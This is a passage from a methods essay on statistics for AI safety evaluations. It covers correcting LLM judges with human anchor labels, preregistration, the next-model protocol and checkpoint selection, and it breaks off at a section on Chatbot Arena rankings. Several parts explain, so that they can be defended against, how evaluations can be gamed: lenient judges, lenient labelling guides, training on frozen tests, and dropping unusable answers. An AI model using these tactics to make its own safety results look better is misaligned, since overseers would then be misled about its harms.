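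The labelled sample must also include answers that the judges cleared. *FinSafetyBench* sampled about 50 flagged and 50 cleared answers for each attack to find missed harms as well as false alarms. But a sample like this overrepresents flagged answers, and the evaluator has to allow for that. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, and people find that 48 of those are harmful, as are 2 of a sample of 50 cleared answers. In the labelled sample, the judge caught 48 of 50 harmful answers, or 96%. But if 4% of all 950 cleared answers are harmful, the judge missed 38 and caught only 48 of 86, or 56%.

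Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This will expose a judge that fails badly, but it cannot distinguish between two good ones. If a judge classifies 90 of 100 answers correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. If only ten of the 100 answers are harmful, the check provides very little information about how often the judge misses harmful answers. Researchers need more labels to choose between judges of similar accuracy and to correct statistically for the chosen judge's remaining errors.

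### Reporting several judges

Beyer and colleagues also suggest reporting results from several popular judges. This shows readers how much the result depends on the judge, but someone still has to decide which result goes in the headline. A developer might treat a model as dangerous if it complies with more than 10% of attacks. Even without the three small judges in Bin Safi's study, Gemma's compliance rate ranges from 7.4% to 19.9%, so it would pass with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and fail with any of the other four. The developer could publish all five rates and still emphasize the 7.4% in its announcement.

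The choice of judge matters less if every judge ranks the defences the same way. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, used one judge for their main table and five others as a check. The six judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, but the new defence did better than its rivals under all of them. This supports the claim that the defence is better, but not any particular success rate.

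Evaluators can instead combine the judges into a panel. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from five companies and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. If the judges err independently and each catches 80% of harmful answers, the four-vote rule catches 74% of them, while a simple majority catches 94%. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, the four-vote rule wrongly flags about 0.05% and a majority about 0.9%. A developer that saw the verdicts before choosing the voting rule could pick one that lowers the reported jailbreak rate. The study kept every judge's verdict, so others with access to them can apply a different rule.

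Those calculations assume that the judges make independent mistakes. But in the Coin Flip audit, when three of the judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed with each other but contradicted the human labels, so a narrow spread between judges can make a wrong success rate look well supported.

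## Choosing a judge when human labels fix what is measured

Since automated judges can share the same mistakes, evaluators need to check a harm rate against anchor labels, which are human labels on a random sample of the tested model's outputs. The evaluation then estimates the share of all outputs that people following the same labelling guide would call harmful. Switching judges changes only how precisely the evaluator can estimate that share, much as adjusting for HIV prevalence changed only the precision of the estimate in the SEARCH trial. A rule fixed in advance could therefore pick the judge from the data.

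### Correcting a judge with human labels

In prediction-powered inference, an automated judge labels every output, people label a small random sample, and the evaluator uses that sample to correct for the judge's errors. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes a version in which the data also determine how much weight the judge's labels get.

Suppose people label n outputs, and the judge labels those and N others. Let Y be 1 if people call an output harmful and 0 if they don't, and let f be the judge's label on the same scale. The estimated harm rate is

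θ̂ = Ȳ + λ × (f̄_rest − f̄_sample).

Here Ȳ is the share of the sample that people call harmful, f̄_sample is the share of the sample that the judge flags, and f̄_rest is the share of the other N outputs that it flags. The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1.

Say people find 44 harmful outputs in a sample of 400, or 11%. The judge flags 19% of the sample but only 18% of the outputs people didn't label, which suggests that the sample contains a slightly higher share of harmful outputs. With λ = 0.48, the estimate falls to 11% + 0.48 × (18% − 19%), or about 10.5%. The judge flags far too many outputs in both groups, but this doesn't matter because the formula uses only the difference between them.

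That difference is zero on average, because the evaluator chose the sample at random. Any λ fixed in advance therefore gives an unbiased estimate. At λ = 1 the evaluator relies on the judge fully, as in the original form of the method. At λ = 0 the judge drops out and only the human labels count, so this setting plays the part of the unadjusted estimator in SEARCH. The variance of the estimate is

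[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² (1 + n/N) Var(f)] / n,

where Cov(Y, f) measures how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. It is smallest at

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)],

which leaves a variance of

(Var(Y) / n) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. If N is much larger than n, about 1 − ρ² of the original variance remains, the same share as when a drug company adjusts for a prognostic score.

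In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ* from the same human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the usual confidence interval is still valid in large samples, and that the best λ never gives larger variance than human labels alone. In their simulations with 10,000 unlabelled cases, the tuned method behaved like the original when predictions were good and like using human labels alone when predictions were poor.

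### Two judges and one harm rate

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10%, and the evaluator has 400 human-labeled outputs and 20,000 unlabeled ones. Judge 1 catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, so its raw rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. Judge 2 catches 60% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, for a raw rate of 6.9%. The table gives the results to expect on average.

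| Method | Raw rate | Best λ | Corrected estimate | Standard error (points) | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 0 | 10% | 1.50 | 12.9% |
| Judge 1 | 18.0% | 0.48 | 10% | 1.18 | 12.3% |
| Judge 2 | 6.9% | 0.81 | 10% | 1.08 | 12.1% |

If the developer must show that the harm rate is below 12.5%, the human labels alone are not precise enough, but adding either judge makes the estimate precise enough to pass. The raw rates would have led to opposite conclusions, since 18% is well above the limit and 6.9% is well below it.

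Judge 2 wins although it misses 40% of the harmful outputs. Judge 1 catches more of them, but because safe outputs outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, half of its flags are false alarms, compared with about one in eight of judge 2's.

The upper bounds in the table come from two-sided 95% intervals. A one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% error in one direction only, would be just under 12.5% for the human labels alone, so the model would pass without a judge. The plan therefore has to specify the type of bound as well as the limit.

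We can also express the gain in extra human labels. Judge 1 makes the 400 labels worth about 650, and judge 2 makes them worth about 770. If a chemist needs half an hour per label, judge 2 saves about 185 hours of work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4. Judge 1 just misses this at 0.39 but would still save about 125 hours, so the rule seems too strict when labels take this much expert time. More automated labels would add very little, since even an unlimited number from judge 2 would make the 400 human labels worth only about 780.

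### The smallest-variance trap

An evaluator without human labels might pick the judge whose raw rate has the smallest variance. Because low rates have small variances, as in the choice between one attempt and fifty, this rule favours the judge that flags the fewest outputs. Over all 20,400 outputs, the standard error would be 0.27 points for judge 1 and 0.18 for judge 2. The evaluator would therefore choose judge 2 and report a harm rate of 6.9%, with a 95% interval from about 6.6% to 7.2%. That rate is wrong, and scoring more outputs would narrow the interval without correcting it.

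The rule chose Judge 2, which also won after correction, but it can also choose a judge that misses most harmful outputs. A third judge that catches 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones would have a raw rate of 1.1% and a standard error of 0.07 points, so the rule would choose it. The rule would rank a program that never flagged anything even higher, because its measured harm rate would be 0% with no variance.

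Correcting with anchor labels reverses this ranking. The third judge's corrected standard error is 1.44 points, barely better than the 1.50 from human labels alone, and the program that flags nothing gives exactly 1.50. When the evaluator measures variance after correction, a judge has an advantage only if it predicts the human labels. A developer can no longer lower the reported rate by proposing a judge that overlooks harm.

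### Other ways to correct a judge

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags harmful outputs and how often it flags safe ones. It then calculates the true harm rate that would produce the judge's raw rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference and gives a variance formula for each. In the two-judge example, these formulas give the following standard errors in percentage points.

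| Correction | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.91 | 1.57 |

All of these methods estimate the same harm rate, but three of the six combinations are less precise than human labels alone (1.50). Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard estimator beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ. An evaluator using such labels can therefore fix the correction in advance and use the data to choose only the judge.

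They also tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used two automated judges on three pairs of models and kept about a tenth of the human votes as labels in each of 1,000 random splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval from the uncorrected judge never contained the true win rate. Tuned prediction-powered intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human labels in each split alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so these weak judges seem to have added nothing. The guarantee that tuning never hurts applies only to large samples.

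*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the Rogan–Gladen idea into a pass-or-fail test. If the true harm rate were exactly at the 12.5% limit, judge 1 would flag 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 87.5%, or 20%, of the outputs. The test sets the passing threshold below this to allow for error in the estimates. With the test's error rate set at 5%, the model passes only if judge 1 flags less than about 17.5% of outputs, or judge 2 less than about 6.6%. The judges flag 18% and 6.9%, so the model in the example would fail with either one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered tests usually detect a safe model more often, but they prefer their own test because it shows how often the judge errs in each direction.

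According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false passes in samples of any size, but the theorem allows them to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the number of labels grows. This excess depends partly on the number of harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample, and the example has only about 40.

### Choosing and correcting with the same labels

The large-sample guarantee covers estimating λ from the labels that also correct the judge, but choosing the judge from those labels adds a risk of bias. Suppose one judge, by luck, catches unusually many of the harmful outputs in the labelled sample. It will look precise, so the rule will tend to pick it. But the sample overstates how well this judge finds harm, so the correction will add too little for the harm it misses in the unlabelled outputs, and the estimate will be too low.

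If two judges are both as accurate as judge 2 and make independent mistakes, and the evaluator always picks the one with the smaller estimated variance, the reported harm rate averages about 9.7% when the true rate is 10%. This bias is small compared with the standard error of 1.08 points, but it favours the developer, and a longer list of similar judges would make it larger. SEARCH's rule avoided this problem because it compared two arms and ignored the direction of the errors, but an evaluator measuring a single, low rate does not have that protection.

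Feng and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the judge on separate labels. With 200 labels for choosing and 200 for correcting, the standard error for judge 2 would be 1.53 points, slightly larger than with all 400 labels and no judge. If evaluators have to reuse labels, Feng and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of options. With two judges as the options, judge 2's upper bound would rise from 12.1% to 12.4%. If human labels alone were a third option, as the unadjusted estimator was in SEARCH, the bound would be 12.6% and the model would fail.

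Cross-fitting wastes fewer labels. Like Hubbard and colleagues' method, it uses each part of the data in turn for choosing and for estimating. The evaluator chooses a judge on one half of the labels, estimates the harm rate with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Every label helps correct a judge, but never the one it helped choose. If the evaluator chooses judge 2 both times, the standard error returns to about 1.08 points. If the evaluator chooses different judges, the two estimates are still of the same harm rate, so their average is easier to interpret than one taken over different cut-offs.

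In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) extend the same idea by using the labels one at a time. Before looking at any labels, they list several values of λ, including 0. The procedure then works like a series of bets that the harm rate is below the limit.

1. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and divides it among the values of λ.

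2. Each new human label, combined with some of the judge's labels, makes every bet grow or shrink.

3. Values of λ that have done well so far get a larger share of the stake on the next label.

4. The model passes if the stake reaches 10.

If the true harm rate is above the limit, the bets cannot make money on average, so the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, however many labels are used. In one of Park and colleagues' simulations, the true rate was 10% and the limit was 12%. The stake moved towards λ = 0.9 when the judge agreed with people 99% of the time, towards 0.5 at 90% agreement, and towards 0 at 70%.

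Park and colleagues also looked for the smallest compressed version of a language model that lost at most 10% of its performance. Choosing by simple averages, whether from true labels or from a judge, led to versions that lost more than that. The adaptive method stayed within the limit. It found smaller versions than using true labels alone did when the judge was good, and did about as well when the judge was poor.

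They varied only λ, but an evaluator could use the same procedure with several judges by treating each combination of judge and λ as one of the bets. The plan would have to fix the order of the labels, since a different order can change whether the stake ever reaches 10.

### Very few labels

The estimate of λ is unreliable with few labels, so Arawjo's software, evalstats, pulls it towards a more stable value and reports no corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests in 2,046 simulated situations with no real effect, and their false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. Tests on the judges' uncorrected scores often gave far more false positives. For scores on a five-point scale, these were most common when agreement between judge and people was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with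 people on individual outputs and still have a small, consistent bias in favour of one group, which a large sample can make statistically significant.

Fifteen labels would be far too few for most safety tests. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 15 has a 21% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case it can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses harm.

### Combining judges

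An evaluator may not need to choose a single judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined 38 judges, using human labels to learn how far to trust each one. The combination predicted labels better than a smaller set with the best judge from each of nine model families, and more elaborate selection methods at best matched it. The tests measured label prediction on general benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to harm rates. But the evaluator can treat a combination as one more candidate and correct it like any other judge. A combination of 38 judges can fit chance patterns in a small sample, so it needs separate labels or cross-fitting even more than a single judge does.

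The best weight can also differ across pairs of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a separate weight, λ, for each pair, so a judge that is unreliable on one pair gets little weight there but can still get more on others. In the paper's simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) weights judges by their estimated reliability without using human labels. In 500 simulated datasets per setting, its 95% intervals contained the true scores close to 95% of the time, while a model that treated all judges as equally reliable did worse as the data grew. But the simulated judges followed the method's assumptions. A method that uses only the judges' verdicts cannot distinguish a mistake the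 judges share, like those in the Coin Flip audit, from the truth.

Other researchers accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range. They calculate this range from the human labels, so there is little room to dispute it. They report an average squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also let the error rates vary with the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

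An evaluator who supplied the range from outside knowledge could steer the result. For example, if a developer assumed that judge 2 catches 90% of harm when it really catches 60%, the raw rate of 6.9% would imply a true harm rate of (6.9% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 6.6%. A plan that allows this type of estimator should require the range to come from the anchor labels.

### Labels from another model

Developers release new models often, so they may want to reuse a judge's measured error rates instead of paying for new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting scores with reused error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected judges put it 12 or 13 points behind. With reused error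 rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind according to one judge and 22 points behind according to another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

The judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. One judge's Youden index (0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this index, so a small mismatch between models can become a large error when the judge is poor.

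Tuned prediction-powered inference needs labels on each tested model's own outputs. In Fiedler's comparison, the method ranked the models correctly but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals were entirely above the true lead of 4.8 points. An unlucky set of labelled questions may explain this, because with a nearly useless judge the result stays close to the estimate from human labels alone. If so, more labels might have fixed the problem, though changing the judge would not have.

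### Repeated requests and rare harms

The calculations so far treat all 20,400 outputs as independent, but they may come from far fewer requests. Suppose the evaluator sent 204 requests 100 times each, and the model always answers some of them harmfully and the rest harmlessly. If the evaluator only wants the harm rate for these 204 requests, a random sample of 400 outputs is enough. If the requests represent a wider class, the standard error is 2.1 points even with a perfect judge, because the data cover only 204 requests. The upper bound would be 14.1%, and the model would fail. Fiedler advises evaluators to resample data in the units of the study's design, which here means whole requests. For the same reason, cross-fitting should keep all the outputs from one request in the same half, as SEARCH kept each pair of communities together.

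Rare harms cause a different problem. If only one output in 1,000 is harmful, 400 random human labels have a 67% chance of including no harmful output. The human labels then don't vary, so they can't correlate with the judge's. As a result, λ is 0 and the formula gives a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of 0. An exact calculation gives an upper 95% bound on the harm rate of about 0.75%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 labels with no harmful outputs.

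People find more harm per label if they label extra flagged outputs and weight them accordingly, but this doesn't help much with harm the judge missed. If people check 200 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, up to about 1.5% of unflagged outputs could still be harmful. For very rare and serious harms, the number of labels experts can produce may limit what an evaluation can show, however good the judge is.

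### The labelling guide

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that some outputs have no single correct label, because the instructions are vague or people reasonably disagree. They used five commercial language models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation method, which forces each human rater to pick one label, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when raters' uncertainty was counted. They add that this problem casts doubt on prediction-powered inference, which depends on the same labels.

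Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are clearly harmful and another 12% are borderline, so that each labeller has a 50% chance of calling any one of them harmful. The measured harm rate then depends on how the evaluator combines three labellers' answers.

| An output counts as harmful if | Harm rate | Against a limit of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All three labellers call it harmful | 5.5% | Pass |
| At least two do | 10.0% | Pass |
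| At least one does | 14.5% | Fail |

The instructions in the labelling guide can have an even larger effect. The harm rate falls to 4% if labellers must call doubtful outputs safe, and rises to 16% if they must call them harmful. These rates measure different things, as do the rates produced by different cut-offs for a judge's score. A developer could therefore still lower the harm rate by writing a lenient guide, even if it can no longer pick a lenient judge.

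The guide can also bias the selection towards a favoured judge. If a developer copies the judge's instructions into the guide, or shows labellers the judge's verdicts, the human labels will shift towards that judge's. The judge will then win the selection with a small standard error, even if independent experts would disagree with both the judge and the labellers. Labellers therefore should not see any judge's verdicts, and the evaluator should fix the guide and the rule for combining answers before anyone labels the new model's outputs. Labellers may also want to skip outputs that are long or hard to understand. Dropping these outputs would make the sample non-random, so the plan needs a rule for them too.

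Cost makes these rules harder to follow. Three chemists who each label 400 outputs at half an hour per output would need 600 hours in total, so a developer will be tempted to use one chemist, or cheaper labellers who cannot tell a working method from a plausible mistake. With one labeller per output, nobody can see how many outputs are borderline. As a compromise, one expert could label all 400 outputs and two others could label a random 50 of them. The evaluator could then publish each person's labels on those 50, so readers can see how much a different way of combining the labels might have changed the harm rate.

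## Registering the analysis before the next model exists

A plan protects readers only if the people who wrote it could not already have seen the results. The SEARCH team locked its code before Balzer knew which communities had received the intervention. Language model evaluations have no such built-in delay, because anyone with access to a model can run it at any time. An evaluator could try fifty sets of instructions, register the one that gave the result they liked best, and then run it again as the official study. The registration date would be correct, but readers would not know about the other 49 attempts.

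Vaccaro suggests that researchers disclose their pilot tests when they register, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Outsiders cannot check the number of prompts, but Vaccaro argues that a written record at least makes lying riskier.

### How far a model's set-up can move a result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a private search could achieve. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of how researchers set up a language model to label their data.

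The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, with five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compared two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if its statistical significance or direction changed.

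Without a deliberate search over models and prompts, the conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These rates weight false positives equally with real effects that were missed or reversed. A researcher who did search could usually get the result they wanted. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was an effect, some combination could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Even a search limited to the seven best models could produce false positives for 69.7% of hypotheses.

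The number of combinations explains part of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 31% is harder to dismiss because it involves no search. But "no effect" here means only that the test with human labels was not significant. It may have missed significance narrowly, and in such borderline cases the false-positive rate was close to 70%.

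The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer accidental errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 13 models to redo the labelling for 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with trained human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and most disagreements were over texts that the coders also disagreed on. But models still disagree with each other on these ambiguous texts, and someone searching for a particular result needs only some disagreement. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also warns that accurate models are not interchangeable when researchers use them to draw conclusions.

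Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination and reporting all the results. This works if researchers register before they search. Correcting a judge with human labels reduces its bias but doesn't stop an evaluator from trying several corrected analyses in private.

### The next-model protocol

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a four-step protocol to bring back the delay.

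1. The researchers develop their analysis on current models, trying as many versions as they like.

2. They register one final version, including the prompts, the settings, the formula for the result, the treatment of unusable answers and a rule for which future models are eligible.

3. They wait for a developer to release an eligible model.

4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model.

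The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Otherwise the researchers could exclude a model whose results they disliked and say it never qualified. The rule can list model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify how to treat any new family a developer launches.

The team tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews came from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the team took the true share of AI reviews to be 0%. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no diet programme between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time, but a dishonest researcher might want to show that such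 a programme had worked.

The team wrote 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) that such a researcher might try. Some used leading language, such as describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. Others added worked examples, put ten items into one prompt or made the model's answers more random. A configuration counted as steering the result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

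The team ran these configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen were already available when the team registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on 31 March, and five more followed. For each steered result, they checked whether the same configuration also steered the next model that gave usable answers.

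| Test | Steered results | Failed to carry over | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 74% | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 73% | 58% to 84% |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 86% | 49% to 97% |

Thomas and colleagues give the first two intervals, and the same formula gives the third. The larger counts include the seven results from the registered run. All three intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula is for independent results and these share the same 100 items and many of the same models.

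A strategic researcher would choose a configuration based on earlier results, so the team tried registering either the one with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had steered the most models so far. At least 60% of the steered results still failed to carry over to the next model.

The team also checked whether the protocol could still detect real effects, since a protocol that never found anything would block every false result too. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat measurement of the first model did. The 53% threshold makes real effects easy to detect, so this check doesn't show how many a stricter test would miss.

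A researcher who registered an analysis on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model from any of the four developers. Waiting for a particular developer takes longer. For OpenAI, the release dates in the study imply an average wait of about 38 days, compared with 14.5 days for any of the four.

### How much of the steering was luck

About a quarter of the steered results replicated on the next model. For the food diaries, that is close to the share of all usable results that reached the 53% threshold (44 of 184, or 24%). A configuration's success on one model therefore barely helped predict whether it would work on the next. This suggests that many of the steered results were luck. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts.

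On this task, then, the protocol mostly replaced a lucky result with a new one. That is useful, as any replication is, but the new result can be lucky too. A conventional one-sided test on 100 pairs would require 59%. Thomas and colleagues chose a lower threshold to make small shifts visible, but chance alone will often cross it, even on a new model. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model.

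The peer reviews show more real steering. Only 12% of all results crossed the 3% bar, but a configuration that had steered one model steered the next 26% of the time. One prompt described AI detection as a promising method and gave the model rules for unclear cases. It crossed the bar on five successive OpenAI models in the study, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and stopped working on GPT-5.5. The main analysis recorded four of these five results as failing to carry over, because the next model to appear usually came from another company. A researcher who had registered the prompt for the next OpenAI model would have succeeded four times out of five.

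Across both tasks, at least half of the steered results failed to carry over when the team looked at one developer at a time, though some of these groups were very small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when they share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, more steered results may carry over.

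The team also had only 11 configurations, which it wrote itself. A determined researcher could test hundreds on every available model and register one that worked on nearly all of them. The researcher could also register several plans and report only the one that succeeded. If each plan has a 27% chance of carrying over, and the outcomes are independent, five plans give about an 80% chance that at least one will.

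Registries can make this harder. AsPredicted, where the team registered its experiment, blocks near-duplicate plans. Data Colada, a research methods blog, describes a system that links similar plans filed within days of each other, so a reader who finds one can find the rest.

Waiting for a newer model without registering the analysis would not offer the same protection. Four of the six models released after the team's registration could still be steered by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search through them would find one that worked.

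### Freezing a safety test before training

An AI developer could use the same idea by freezing a safety test before it trains the checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that the test will assess. Current proposals set later deadlines. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for evaluators to register the types of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling and the decision criteria before the deployment decision. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to register a protocol after they develop the evaluation but before they run it, and to state which deviations they will allow. Under either proposal, a developer could still privately try versions of the test on the finished model before registering.

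An earlier deadline would stop the developer from picking a judge because it misses the new model's harmful answers, but the developer could still pick one that misses most models' harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled none of Gemma's answers as compliant in Bin Safi's study, would probably be lenient towards Gemma's successor too. Narrowing the definition of harm would help the developer even more reliably, since it can never raise any model's harm rate. The developer therefore still has to justify its definition of harm, however early it registers the test.

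Freezing one judge is also risky, because it may mis-score outputs written in the new model's style. The developer could instead freeze the candidate judges, the labelling guide and the rule for choosing a judge, then apply the rule to human labels on the new model's outputs. The developer could not have tried the rule on those outputs before freezing it, because the model did not exist yet.

### Changes after registration

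Even a locked plan may need changes. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models could work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds, such as one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file and stored it in git, a version-control system. The file has a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character. Correcting a flaw requires a new version with its own label, and the old version stays in place.

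For two of the three worlds, the main results come from a round in which Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking models to organise their rules into the smallest possible set. Each version has its own label, so readers can see this change. But the tested models already existed, so Zhang could have tried any number of prompts on them before the first version without readers knowing. The owner of a git repository can also rewrite its history, so a developer using this method for a safety test should give the commit hash to an outsider on the day it freezes the plan.

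An OpenAI study shows how much a late change can matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used an automated judge to count 20 types of misbehaviour. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release, but Thomas and colleagues date the release to 5 March.

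After the release, the team improved its procedure and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team says none of its members looked at the real outcomes until the next day. It then found and corrected mistakes in the figures it was comparing with the forecasts. The table gives the p-values for two claims at each stage.

| Version | Better than assuming no change from the last model | Better than forecasts from existing tests |
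|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| Registered 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The evidence for the second claim went from weak to strong to borderline, although each change had a reasonable explanation. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions and decline to call the last result confirmatory. By 20 April the outcomes they wanted to predict had already happened, so readers have to trust that nobody had looked at them. The March forecasts depend much less on that trust, and they showed no significant advantage on either claim.

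### When the new model arrives

Freezing the elicitation too early could hide what a new model can do. Suppose a developer fixes a test that allows one hour per task, with tools built for its old model, and the new model can work productively for ten hours. The frozen test would make the new model look less dangerous than it is. The plan could let evaluators add time, tools or better prompts after trying them on separate practice tasks. They would then run both the frozen and improved versions on the real tasks and use the higher danger score as the result. Taking the higher of two noisy scores exaggerates the danger slightly, but it prevents the developer from passing by weakening the test.

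The developer also sees the model long before anyone else. It can run a frozen test on interim checkpoints during training, then train the model to handle the test's requests without making it safer on others. An outside evaluator could prevent this by keeping the test items secret until the developer names the checkpoint it wants to release.

The developer must also name that checkpoint before seeing any scores. Suppose it has five checkpoints that each give harmful answers 12% of the time, and a checkpoint passes if fewer than 10% of 200 answers are harmful. Each has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, at least one of the five will pass about 59% of the time.

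Rules for unusable answers need similar care. Thomas and colleagues retried each unusable answer once and dropped it if the retry also failed. If more than half of a model's answers on a task were unusable, they dropped the model's results for that task. This removed Gemini 3 Pro Preview from both tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the food diaries. Dropped answers can also affect the results that remain. The highest figure for the food diaries was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.9%, which must be 39 of 62 usable answers, since no other possible count rounds to it. If the other 38 answers had been usable, the figure could have been anywhere from 39% to 77%.

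A safety evaluator needs an answer about the model the developer is about to release, so they can't drop it and wait for the next one as a researcher could. A developer could also exploit the rule for dropping answers. If the test discards answers over a length limit, and complete instructions for making a chemical tend to be long, the measured harm rate will be too low. The plan could instead count every unusable answer as harmful until a person has read it, which would give the developer a reason to fix the problems that make answers unusable.

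## Chatbot Arena: reporting the best of many private tests

The problem of picking a checkpoint after seeing its score also arises on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Its operators score every model with one published formula that the tested companies can't change. But those companies can test many unreleased models privately and choose which ones to release and have ranked.

### How the ranking works

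A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators fit these votes to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

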